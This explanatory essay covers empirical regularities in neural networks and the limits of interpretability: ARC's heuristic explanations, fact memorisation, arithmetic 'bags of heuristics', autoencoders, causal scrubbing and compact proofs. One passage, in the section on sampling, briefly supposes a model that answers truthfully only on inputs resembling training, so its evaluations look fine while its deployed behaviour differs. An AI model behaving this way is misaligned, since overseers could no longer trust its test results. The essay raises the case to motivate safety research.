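# Empirical regularities in neural networks and the limits of explaining model behaviour

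## What is an empirical regularity in a neural network, and what would explain it?

An empirical regularity in a neural network is a pattern in the network's behaviour that people have observed to hold but that nobody can derive from the network's structure. A standard example is that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, reliably continues the word "Barack" with "Obama", although nothing in its design requires this. Anyone who wants to explain the model's behaviour has to decide what, if anything, the explanation should include about this pattern.

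Researchers in AI safety care about this because they want to predict what a model will do in untested situations, and they need a reason to believe such predictions. Much of the debate comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests and works on formal explanations of how neural networks behave.

### Weights, training and loss

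A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed curve. The result is the neuron's activation, which is passed to the next neurons. The weights (or parameters) are the strengths of the connections between neurons. A modern model has trillions of them, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026).

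Engineers decide how the neurons connect, but training sets the weights, which start out random. A program feeds the network an example and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is bad. A language model turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word, and its loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 99%, the loss is about 0.01; if it was 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. The network learns to predict "Obama" after "Barack" without anyone writing that rule, because the training text contains "Barack Obama" many times and weights that make "Obama" likely there give a lower loss.

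(Scaling laws, the smooth curves along which loss falls as developers train larger networks on more data, are also empirical regularities, but they hold across networks and not in the behaviour of a single one, so they fall outside the subject.)

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers have every weight of a neural network, can compute its output for any input, can repeat any experiment exactly and can alter any part of the network. They liken this to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. Yet the network's behaviour as a whole remains hard to understand or predict. No part of the network is hidden from measurement, so our understanding of "Barack" and "Obama" must be missing something else.

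### Claims about behaviour are averages

Suppose someone has trained a small network to read a list of ten numbers and report the position of the second largest, and says that it is right 85% of the time. The claim is incomplete until we know which lists the network was tested on. If the numbers lie far apart, the task is easy and the network might almost always be right. If the two or three largest numbers are nearly tied, the same network might do much worse.

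The claim requires an input distribution, which gives the probability that each input occurs. Let D(x) be the probability of the list x, and let s(x) be 1 if the network gets x right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The accuracy is then the sum of D(x)·s(x) over all possible lists, or the average of s over D. Most claims about a model's behaviour have this form. For example, "the model causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses" is a claim about the average of s when s(x) is 1 if the model causes a catastrophe on input x and 0 if it doesn't.

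Some input distributions have an exact definition, such as "ten numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1". When the network and the distribution are both exactly defined, the network's accuracy is a computational fact. The definitions determine it even if nobody has calculated it, just as the definition of a prime determines how many primes lie below a trillion. Other distributions exist only as a set of examples. Michael Winer of ARC points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that no analysis of a chatbot's network could reveal how often people ask it for help with homework or advice about a relationship, so somebody has to measure this.

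### What would count as an explanation

One could respond in several ways to the question of why the accuracy is 85%. The first is sampling, which means running the network on many random lists and counting the right answers. The second is to give a human-readable account of the network's parts, such as "these neurons find the largest number, those cancel it, and the rest find the largest of what remains". The third is to prove that the accuracy is at least some figure, either by checking every list or by deriving a bound that covers them all. The fourth is a heuristic argument, which estimates the accuracy from the structure people have found in the network and treats everything else as unrelated by default.

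Heuristic arguments are probably the least familiar of these. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates them with the decimal digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but if we treat the digits as random, a tenth is the natural estimate until someone points out a pattern that changes it.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer networks and produce human-readable accounts of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that such an account should match the network's activations layer by layer, as well as its outputs. Researchers disagree about how close anyone can get to a complete account of this kind. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports an estimate by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.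 In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that a neuron with a clear meaning may still do something else in combination with others, which makes it hard to guarantee that the picture is complete. Nanda's team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate practical problems, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

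### What sampling can and cannot establish

Sampling is a strong competitor to all of this because its precision does not depend on the size or complexity of the network. If the true accuracy is 85%, an estimate from 100 random lists will typically be off by about 3.6 percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 lists by about 0.36. (The typical error is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / N, where N is the number of lists.) Sampling is therefore the natural baseline, and a method for understanding a network should predict the network's average behaviour at least as well for the same amount of computation.

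Sampling works badly for rare events, since noticing something that happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs takes on the order of 10¹⁸ runs. Even with more runs, sampling shows only that a pattern holds on D, not why it holds. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to it in 2026 as its executive director, gives an example in *returning to arc* (2026). He can generate mathematics problems from a simple distribution, give them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and report that it solves a high share of them. But he cannot predict that share by analysing how GPT-5.6 works, so he has to run the model to find out.

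He thinks this ignorance is at the root of the alignment problem, because someone who doesn't know why a network works also doesn't know which changes to its inputs would make it stop working. For example, a model that answers truthfully on all inputs and one that does so only when its inputs look like training may get identical scores on the training distribution, with 100 samples or with 100 billion. Their answers differ only on inputs that the sampler never drew, and predicting that difference requires knowing why each model scored well.

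ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the difference as one between induction and deduction. A sampler infers from a run of successes that some reason for them exists, without learning what it is. ARC wants estimates that start from the reason, and calls them mechanistic. Suppose a network reads n bits and outputs a number, and a rough analysis of its structure gives an average output of 0. If the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, the sampling estimate of the average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is practically 0 for any sizeable n, because it includes the 100 observed outputs but leaves the estimate for all other inputs at 0.

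This rule looks perverse, since most people would bet on 1 after 100 ones in a row. ARC replies that if the network really does output 1 everywhere, a short explanation of that fact exists, and the estimating algorithm should have to receive it before answering 1. ARC's Winer extends the rule to the insides of the network. If two neurons moved together on 100 samples, one may not conclude from this that they do so in general. He also concedes that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so for now the rule is a guide to which methods ARC accepts, not a theorem about them.

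### What kind of explanation ARC is after

Most interpretability research aims for explanations that people can read. ARC has given up that requirement. It imagines an explanation, π, written in a formal language that nobody has yet fully worked out. π may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm takes π and the network's weights as input and estimates the network's average behaviour.

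An early, encouraging result came in 2026, when ARC published a method for estimating the average output of an untrained network, whose weights are random, without running it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a plain type of layered network, the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. But an untrained network has learned nothing from data, so the result does not explain patterns like the one between "Barack" and "Obama".

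Christiano describes the larger plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its work obsolete. ARC's critics are much less hopeful, and one of their main reasons is that the first bet seems false for some ordinary patterns.

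### Three patterns that look alike from outside

To judge that objection, one has to keep apart some cases that a mere count would not distinguish.

That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a fact about the data, and GPT-2's weights carry the association because the training text did. The text did because of the 2008 election and a great deal of earlier history, none of which is inside GPT-2. Someone who examined every weight could find out where the association is stored and how the network retrieves it, but not why it was in the text.

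Some features of a network's behaviour are accidents of its weights, with no reason behind them. ARC gives the example of a circuit, a small program made of logic gates, that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis predicts that it outputs 1 half of the time, but the true figure is 49%. Part of the explanation is that only the first ten bits affect the output, so the circuit in effect has 1,024 different inputs rather than 2¹⁰⁰. With so few inputs, the missing percentage point can be ordinary luck, since 1,024 flips of a fair coin should give 512 heads, give or take about 16, and 49% is about 502. If the output had depended on all 100 bits in a similarly haphazard way, a shortfall of a whole percentage point would have been far too large to be luck, and we would have looked for a cause. Here, the only way to learn that the figure is 49% and not 50% is to go through the cases.

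Some computational facts hold for reasons nobody has found yet. One example is how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a fixed opponent. The rules of chess and the two players' programs determine the answer. The program need not have copied the queen's value from human games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network, had no training set, and ARC's Winer notes that the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. Yet nobody derives the queen's value from the rules. Players say a queen is worth about nine pawns because of long experience.

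Suppose we train a second network on the same text from a different random start. "Obama" will almost certainly still follow "Barack", though it may not if we change the text. An accident of the weights should disappear with the new start. The queen's importance in chess should remain, and in that case there is no text to change. With only one network, however, an accident and an undiscovered reason can be very hard to tell apart, because both are computational facts for which we have a measured number but no derivation. Failing to find a reason is weak evidence that none exists, particularly in a network with trillions of parameters.

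Authors use "empirical regularity" for different parts of this list, which has caused some confusion. In earlier descriptions of its agenda, ARC applied the term both to weights tuned to match averages in real-world data and to the value of a queen in chess. Since 2026 ARC has used it only for facts about data, because it now believes that everything purely computational can be explained. Authors usually call accidents of the weights something else, such as "randomness" or "noise". Under the broad definition, all of these are empirical regularities as long as nobody can derive them.

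ARC had listed empirical regularities among its open subproblems before David Matolcsi made them the centre of a public critique. Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the agenda. In a post later in 2025, he called the topic his biggest fear about finding the explanations ARC was looking for. He reported that he and his colleagues had often postponed their hardest questions until someone could solve this one, and that they had made no real progress on it. He worried that if an explanation can include "Obama" following "Barack" as a brute fact, it is unclear what prevents it from including a model's good behaviour in tests as a brute fact too.

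## What do interpretability methods find when a network has memorised a pattern?

Tracing each step by which a network gets from "Barack" to "Obama" might show that the association is not a brute fact. Researchers who tried this with similar facts found the part of the network responsible for recalling them but could not explain how it does so, and some concluded that there may be little more to find.

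### Athletes and their sports

In December 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts about how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team tested Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on 1,500 real athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. They gave the model prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and disabled various parts of the network to see which parts were not needed to recall the sport.

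Five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons remained. They turn the tokens of a name (the units of text a language model reads, here a first name or a surname) into activations from which a weighted sum gives the sport. So the team knew where the lookup happens and what its inputs and outputs are, but not how the five layers compute the outputs from the inputs.

It tested several guesses. One was that single neurons recognise a full name, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan", and pass the athlete's sport straight to the output. Another was that the earlier layers turn each name into a unique code, which the later layers look up. The measurements counted against the simple version of each guess, but they did not exclude many slightly more complicated variants, which were harder to test.

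The fourth post argues that this failure is not very surprising. It calls a task pure memorisation if earlier examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't tell you which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The post also distinguishes macrofeatures from microfeatures. A macrofeature, such as an edge on the left side of a picture, is shared by many inputs and could support a general rule. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", belongs to one input or a few very similar ones.

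A mechanistic explanation normally breaks a computation into steps, each with a meaningful result. In the post's terms, each result has to be a macrofeature that helps to determine the answer. But if the network could work out such a feature from an athlete's name, it could also use it to guess the sport of athletes it had never seen, and the task would not be pure memorisation. So a network that purely memorises has no such intermediate results. The team did find macrofeatures in the five layers, such as whether the first name is George, but these just pass through to the end and do little to explain how the network finds the sport.

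We can still describe a neuron in such a network exactly by listing its output for every athlete, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network's output is a sum of many such lists, and training has adjusted them until the total is highest for the right sport. But this description only repeats the table of athletes and sports in a less convenient form.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of pure memorisation, so the more important question is how purely networks memorise ordinary facts. The post acknowledges that names carry some clues. The last token of an athlete's name predicts the sport somewhat better than an uninformed guess, and the model may also pick up on the cultural origin of names. English plurals are a clearer mixed case, because adding "s" works for most nouns but the rest, like "children", have to be memorised. One can reasonably look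 for the rule inside a network, but the exceptions will still be stored as a lookup table.

The argument also does not settle whether the storage has some describable organisation, even if none of its steps means anything about athletes. Later work provides some evidence that it does. Researchers have found neurons that contribute to a whole relation, although no single neuron fully encodes a fact. They have also found that models often reach the right answer by adding up several contributions, each too weak to produce it alone.

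Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. The Stanford group therefore tried the reverse approach and constructed MLPs that store a given set of facts. Its *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) explains the construction, an encoder followed by a linear decoder. The number of weights it needs grows with the number of facts at the same rate as the theoretical minimum.

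We can therefore understand completely how a hand-built network stores arbitrary facts. This doesn't mean we understand Pythia, because gradient descent may not find the same construction. Even in a hand-built network, the pairing of LeBron James with basketball would still be a fact about the data, just as "Obama" following "Barack" is.

### Why the table cannot be made shorter

Suppose each of the 1,500 athletes could play any of the three sports. There are then 3¹⁵⁰⁰ possible tables, and specifying the correct one takes log₂(3¹⁵⁰⁰), or about 2,377 bits. A cleverer notation would not shorten the description of most tables, because there are too few short descriptions. Descriptions 20 bits shorter could cover only about one table in a million. The real table takes somewhat fewer bits, since the sports are not equally common and names carry some clues, but no rule will replace most of it.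 By contrast, the short description "add the two numbers" covers as many sums as we like.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, make the same distinction between arbitrary facts, whose truth nobody can determine from the training data, and systematic facts such as arithmetic. They prove that a language model must produce false statements about arbitrary facts at a certain rate if it is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur. This is true for any network design, even with perfect data. But they find no statistical reason for such errors on arithmetic, or on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data.

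Kalai and colleagues give a formal model of arbitrary facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Each prompt, such as a question about somebody's birthday, has a set of possible responses, and the correct one is picked at random. A prompt is a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the training data. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of singletons to predict how often new cases will come up. If 200 out of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of future statements will probably concern people who haven't appeared at all. A model has no basis for answering questions about those people, so it can only guess or admit that it doesn't know.

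This helps to explain why "Obama" follows "Barack" so dependably. The paper notes that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many texts mention it. The reliability of a memorised fact depends heavily on how often it appeared in the data, and someone who looks only at the network cannot independently check that count.

If a table can't be shortened, the network needs enough capacity to store it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity. They distinguish generalisation, which is what a model has learned about the process that produced its training data, from unintended memorisation, which is what it has learned about the particular dataset. The two are hard to separate in ordinary text, so the researchers trained models on uniformly random data, where there is nothing to generalise from and everything a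 model learns about the data must be memorised.

The amount a model has memorised is how many fewer bits it takes to encode the data with the model than without it. For example, a random label with eight equally likely values takes 3 bits to encode. If a trained model gives the correct label a probability of one half, encoding the label with the model takes only 1 bit, since −log₂(½) = 1, so the model has memorised the other 2 bits.

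Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. As the random dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose to a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 1.5 billion parameters could therefore hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes, of patternless data. When they trained models on larger and larger datasets, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to generalise, and unintended memorisation fell.

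Other experiments have found capacities different from 3.6 bits per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in models that saw each invented fact 1,000 times. That capacity remained when they stored each weight with 8 bits of precision, but fell to 0.7 bits per parameter with 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment of Morris and colleagues with random labels and its own family of small transformers (the network design behind nearly all language models), and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. In all three sets of experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) relies on that proportion to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. It takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the likely range, well above the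 0.8 found in the small transformers.

The athletes' table is small, so its size doesn't explain the difficulty. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would fit into about 660 parameters, while the five layers have around 50,000 neurons with thousands of weights each. Those layers also store much else, but there must be an enormous number of ways to fit such a small table into so many weights, and nothing in training favours the ones that people can understand.

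### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Unlike an arbitrary fact, the answer to 226 − 68 follows from a short rule that solves every subtraction problem, so one might hope to find that rule inside a network that can subtract. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for it in four pre-trained language models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems with two numbers and one of the four basic operations. Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it can't simply work digit by digit as a child would.

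The researchers began with activation patching, which measures how much a part of the network matters by overwriting its activations. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one part's activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer shifted towards the second problem's, that part carried information that the model uses. They found a circuit in which a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there.

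To check that they had found the right parts, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation and looked at the score the model gave to the correct answer. Let NL be that score divided by the highest score of any answer. The circuit's faithfulness is then

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every part has been averaged out. F was 0.96 on average over the four operations. Within the MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 1.5% of them, which makes 3,200 neurons for each operation.

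Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons was active and found that many followed a simple pattern. One neuron is strongly active on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within some interval. The model answers 158 because several such neurons happen to raise its score at once. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule the researchers had defined.

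Deleting neurons confirmed that the rules contribute to the model's answers. When the researchers removed all neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that type applies, and by less on other problems. They could also identify the neurons that matter for a particular problem using only the numbers in it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both at the end of training and at every earlier stage they examined. The rules also developed gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

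They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Two things count in favour of accepting this as an explanation. It is shorter than a table of answers, since 3,200 neurons handle the roughly 500,000 addition problems in which both numbers and their sum lie between 0 and 1,000. It also makes predictions that could have turned out false, such as which neurons one must remove to spoil a given answer.

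Almost any computation can be broken down into simple rules if the list of rules can be as long as we like. A processor is hard to understand even though each of its billions of logic gates is simple. Calling a network a "bag of heuristics" therefore explains very little unless we limit how many rules there may be, how complicated each can be and how they may interact. ARC proposes counting an explanation's length in bits against it, and by that measure a list of 3,200 rules does worse than the rule for addition.

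The errors seem to me a more serious problem than the length. The faithfulness of 0.96 was measured only on problems that the model had answered correctly. When the researchers compared 50 correct with 50 incorrect answers, they expected to find fewer applicable rules behind the incorrect ones, but on average found more. The rules did give the right answer slightly less total support on average when the model was wrong, but this difference can't be used to predict which problems the model will miss. Arithmetic and training explain well why the model gets 226 − 68 right, but its wrong answer to a similar problem may just be an accident of how thousands of small contributions add up in these weights.

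(Nikankin and colleagues also caution that people defined the types of rule, and that models which read one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.)

### What autoencoders leave over

The arithmetic study could read its neurons one at a time. Often this doesn't work, because a network represents more things than it has neurons and a single neuron responds to several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate them. It takes the list of a layer's activations on one input, x, and rebuilds it as

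x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … .

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction that ideally has one meaning, such as "plays basketball", and each f is the strength of that direction on this input. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so each input uses only a few directions. The rebuilt x̂ never quite equals x. The difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and it contains everything the autoencoder has no direction for.

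Anthropic's attribution graphs extend this idea from one layer to the path between a prompt and the model's response. The researchers train a replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are meant to be readable features. For a given prompt, they draw the active features as nodes, with arrows showing how strongly one node affects another. Because the replacement is imperfect, they also add error nodes, which supply whatever is missing so that the final output matches the model's. No arrows lead into an error node, so we learn how much it contributed to the answer but not what produced it, and we have to treat it as a brute fact for that prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 paper on what the graphs reveal, therefore claims only that they "partially trace" the steps a model takes.

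A single percentage for the unexplained part can mislead. Researchers can measure how much of x is missing, how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x, or how much of an answer's support comes from error nodes, and these measures may disagree. If a tenth of x is missing, that tenth might be unused by later layers, or it might encode which sport Michael Jordan plays. The arithmetic study had a similar mismatch on a small scale. Its circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.96, although 9% of the most important neurons matched no known rule.

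Memorised facts are probably overrepresented in what an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An autoencoder has a limited number of directions, and training tends to use them for common patterns. A direction for an athlete who appears once in ten million inputs would hardly reduce the average error. A very large autoencoder might have one anyway, but it would show only that the model had recognised the athlete, not how the weights get from the name to the sport. Some of the remaining error may be small deviations without any pattern, which also complicate proofs about networks.

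The features that researchers find depend partly on their method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and studied a task in which the model has to continue with a number greater than an earlier one. Researchers had analysed the same behaviour in the same model with other methods in 2023. Goodfire found relevant, interpretable features, including unexpected ones for odd and even numbers, but the mechanism differed in places from the earlier account. A pattern that one method leaves in its error nodes may therefore be part of another method's explanation, which is a reason not to treat error nodes as proof that no pattern exists.

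### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

When there are several accounts of the same behaviour, we need a way to check them that doesn't depend on how convincing they sound. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a way to test hypotheses about how a network produces a behaviour on a given dataset. If a hypothesis implies that certain differences between inputs don't matter to some part of the network, swapping that part's activations between those inputs should preserve the network's behaviour.

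Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. One hypothesis to test is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C and the third number are irrelevant.

1. Draw an input from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7).
2. For part A, draw another input on which the proposed check has the same result. (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3. Run the network on it and use A's activation from that run.
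3. Do the same for part B with a separate draw, which must have a second number greater than 3.
4. For part C, use the activation from any input at all, since C is supposed not to matter.
5. Let D work with this mixture, and compare the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

In a deeper network, the procedure starts from the output and applies the same rule to each earlier part, so one run can mix activations from dozens of inputs. Researchers repeat the procedure many times and compare the average loss with that of the original network. Redwood puts the result on a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers.

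Redwood first tried it on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, testing three claims about how the network does this. A broad claim about which attention heads matter, combined with details about some of them, recovered 88% of the performance. The broad claim combined with details about another head recovered 84%, and all three together recovered 72%. Redwood then tested explanations of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B … A", the model predicts B. The usual simple account of how two layers of attention do this recovered only 35%. Redwood raised this to 86% by letting information flow along more paths, but this made the account considerably more complicated.

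Such a percentage is harder to interpret than it looks. Some months later, one of the method's developers wrote that he no longer thought he knew how to interpret the scores. An explanation that recovers 86% might be nearly right, or it might leave out exactly what we need to know for safety. He considered the results strong evidence against the explanations people had offered, and this helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. Others have since reported that explanations of very small networks, such as those trained on modular arithmetic, hold up well under the test.

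The general approach survives in a more developed form in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a theory of when a readable algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged, but Geiger and colleagues' line of work also uses swaps that should change the output, and checks that it changes as the algorithm predicts.

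Suppose we apply the test to the memorised facts about athletes, with the hypothesis that what matters inside the five layers is which athlete the prompt names. Every athlete differs in this respect, so under this hypothesis we can only replace an activation with itself. The scrubbed network is then identical to the original and scores 100%, although we have learned nothing about how it works. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many swaps that could have lowered it, and a lookup table allows none. The test alone therefore gives no reason to reject an explanation that just lists what the network does, which is close to Matolcsi's worry about brute facts.

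A false hypothesis can also pass because of a correlation in the test data. Suppose part of the network represents whether an athlete plays baseball, but someone claims it represents whether the athlete's first name is George. If every baseball player in the test data is named George and every George plays baseball, both descriptions sort the athletes into the same two groups, so they permit the same swaps and get the same score. A single George who plays basketball would distinguish them, but the test can only use inputs from the dataset. When the correlation is strong but not perfect, the false description loses a few points, which is easy to overlook when even good explanations score 86%.

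Correlations inside the network can also mislead by making the scrubbed network perform better than it should. Suppose two parts each add random interference with a variance of 1 to the output, and the interference is always the same in both. Together they contribute a variance of 4. If the hypothesis treats the two parts as unrelated, the test takes their activations from different inputs, and the variance drops to 2. The scrubbed network then has less interference than the real one, which can hide a loss of performance elsewhere.

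Redwood suggests letting an adversary add whatever detail to a hypothesis changes its score most. If an addition changes the score a lot, the hypothesis left out something important. This would expose the shared interference, because an adversary could add that the two parts vary together. It would not help with the Georges, because adding detail about first names does not change the score on data where George and baseball always coincide.

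## Why do proofs about a network fail on errors that have no structure?

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation only on the inputs in a dataset, and a hypothesis that treats every input as a separate case passes automatically. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, and we can penalize its length so that a mere list of cases no longer counts as a success. But a proof must allow for everything it hasn't ruled out, including coincidences that never occur in the network.

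### What a proof about accuracy consists of

Suppose a network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. If all sequences are equally likely, the input distribution is formally defined and the network's accuracy can be computed. One can then try to prove a theorem such as "this network is right on at least 95% of all sequences".

To prove that a network has at least a certain accuracy, researchers write a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and returns a percentage. They prove mathematically that this percentage never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Then they run the verifier on their network, and the record of that run completes the proof. The run is by far the longest part, so its number of computing steps is a good measure of the proof's length.

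A verifier can also take an explanation of the network as input, but it must not assume the explanation is true. Otherwise, someone could supply the explanation "this network is always right" and get a guarantee of 100% accuracy.

Two verifiers work without any explanation. One runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof is exact, but it gets at least 64 times longer with each number added to the sequence. The other immediately returns 0%, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy but a useless one. An explanation is valuable if it leads to a verifier that is much faster than brute force and still proves a high lower bound.

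By this standard a lookup table gets no credit, because checking it entry by entry is brute force. For the 1,500 memorised athletes, though, brute force is feasible and may be the best anyone can do.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) carried out this programme for the task above, which they call Max-of-K, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers from different random starts, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

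The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score and turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. The score rises by about 1.24 when a number is larger by one. Since the shares depend exponentially on the scores, a 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 39 and about 41 times as much as a 37. The head then raises each number's output score in proportion to the attention it received, so the largest number normally gets the highest output score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy barely changed.

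The "cubic" proof uses only a little of this. It shows that if a transformer of this kind is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on more complicated ones. To cover (5, 12, 40, 37), for example, the verifier keeps the 40 and the final 37 and fills the other places with at most one other number, as in (5, 5, 40, 37) or (12, 12, 40, 37). It therefore checks on the order of 64³ combinations of three numbers instead of all 64⁴ sequences.

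Shorter proofs avoid even the combinations of three. They rely on more of the mechanism, such as the fact that a number well below the largest gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters. They also look for the worst case of each part of the network separately. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every model. These are the averages for four of them:

| Proof | Computing steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
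|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores | about 2 million | 31.6% |

(The cheapest treatment saves hardly any steps in a network this small, but it would save more in a larger one.)

The networks are the same in every row and almost always right. The guarantee falls from 99.9% to 31.6% only because the shorter proofs rule out fewer possibilities.

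The cubic proof still takes far less computation than brute force. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers, a task for which brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ steps, or roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

The researchers measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting the numbers that someone would still have to find by observation if the proof's assumptions about structure were correct. Fewer remaining numbers mean more understanding. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each combination of an input sequence and a possible output. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000, so shorter proofs tend to require more understanding.

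Several of the proofs treat the attention scores as if they followed one simple pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. Across the 151 networks, a proof of the same length tends to guarantee a higher accuracy where this pattern fits better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, since the bound reflects the explanation's accuracy and the proof's length reflects how simple the explanation is.

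### How small errors become a useless bound

We can recover some of the lost accuracy by finding more structure. Suppose one part of a network adds a quantity k to a score and another part subtracts the same k, where k lies between 0 and 10 depending on the input. The two cancel, but if we take the worst case of each part separately, we use k = 0 for the addition and k = 10 for the subtraction, and conclude that the score could drop by 10. Cancelling k before taking the worst case removes this false drop. A trick of this kind raised the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

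The trick only works with a shared quantity that someone can name. In the Max-of-K networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. The pattern "larger numbers score higher" is about 600 times as strong in the product as the next strongest pattern. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices, and the remaining entries looked like random draws from a bell curve. They call this remainder structureless noise.

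For one of the 151 networks, they compared several ways to bound how much the noise can change the difference between two numbers' scores. Multiplying out the four noise matrices gives the true answer, just under 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise is harmless. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, and a short proof is supposed to avoid that step.

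A method that takes less computation is to find the most that each of the four matrices can stretch any list of numbers, and multiply the four results. This gives a bound of about 43. The true value could be that high only if the direction each matrix stretches most were also the direction the next one stretches most. In matrices of noise, nothing makes these directions line up. A measure of each matrix's size that takes even less computation gives a bound of 2,732. The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so with this bound we could not even rule out that the network gives more attention to 0 than to 63.

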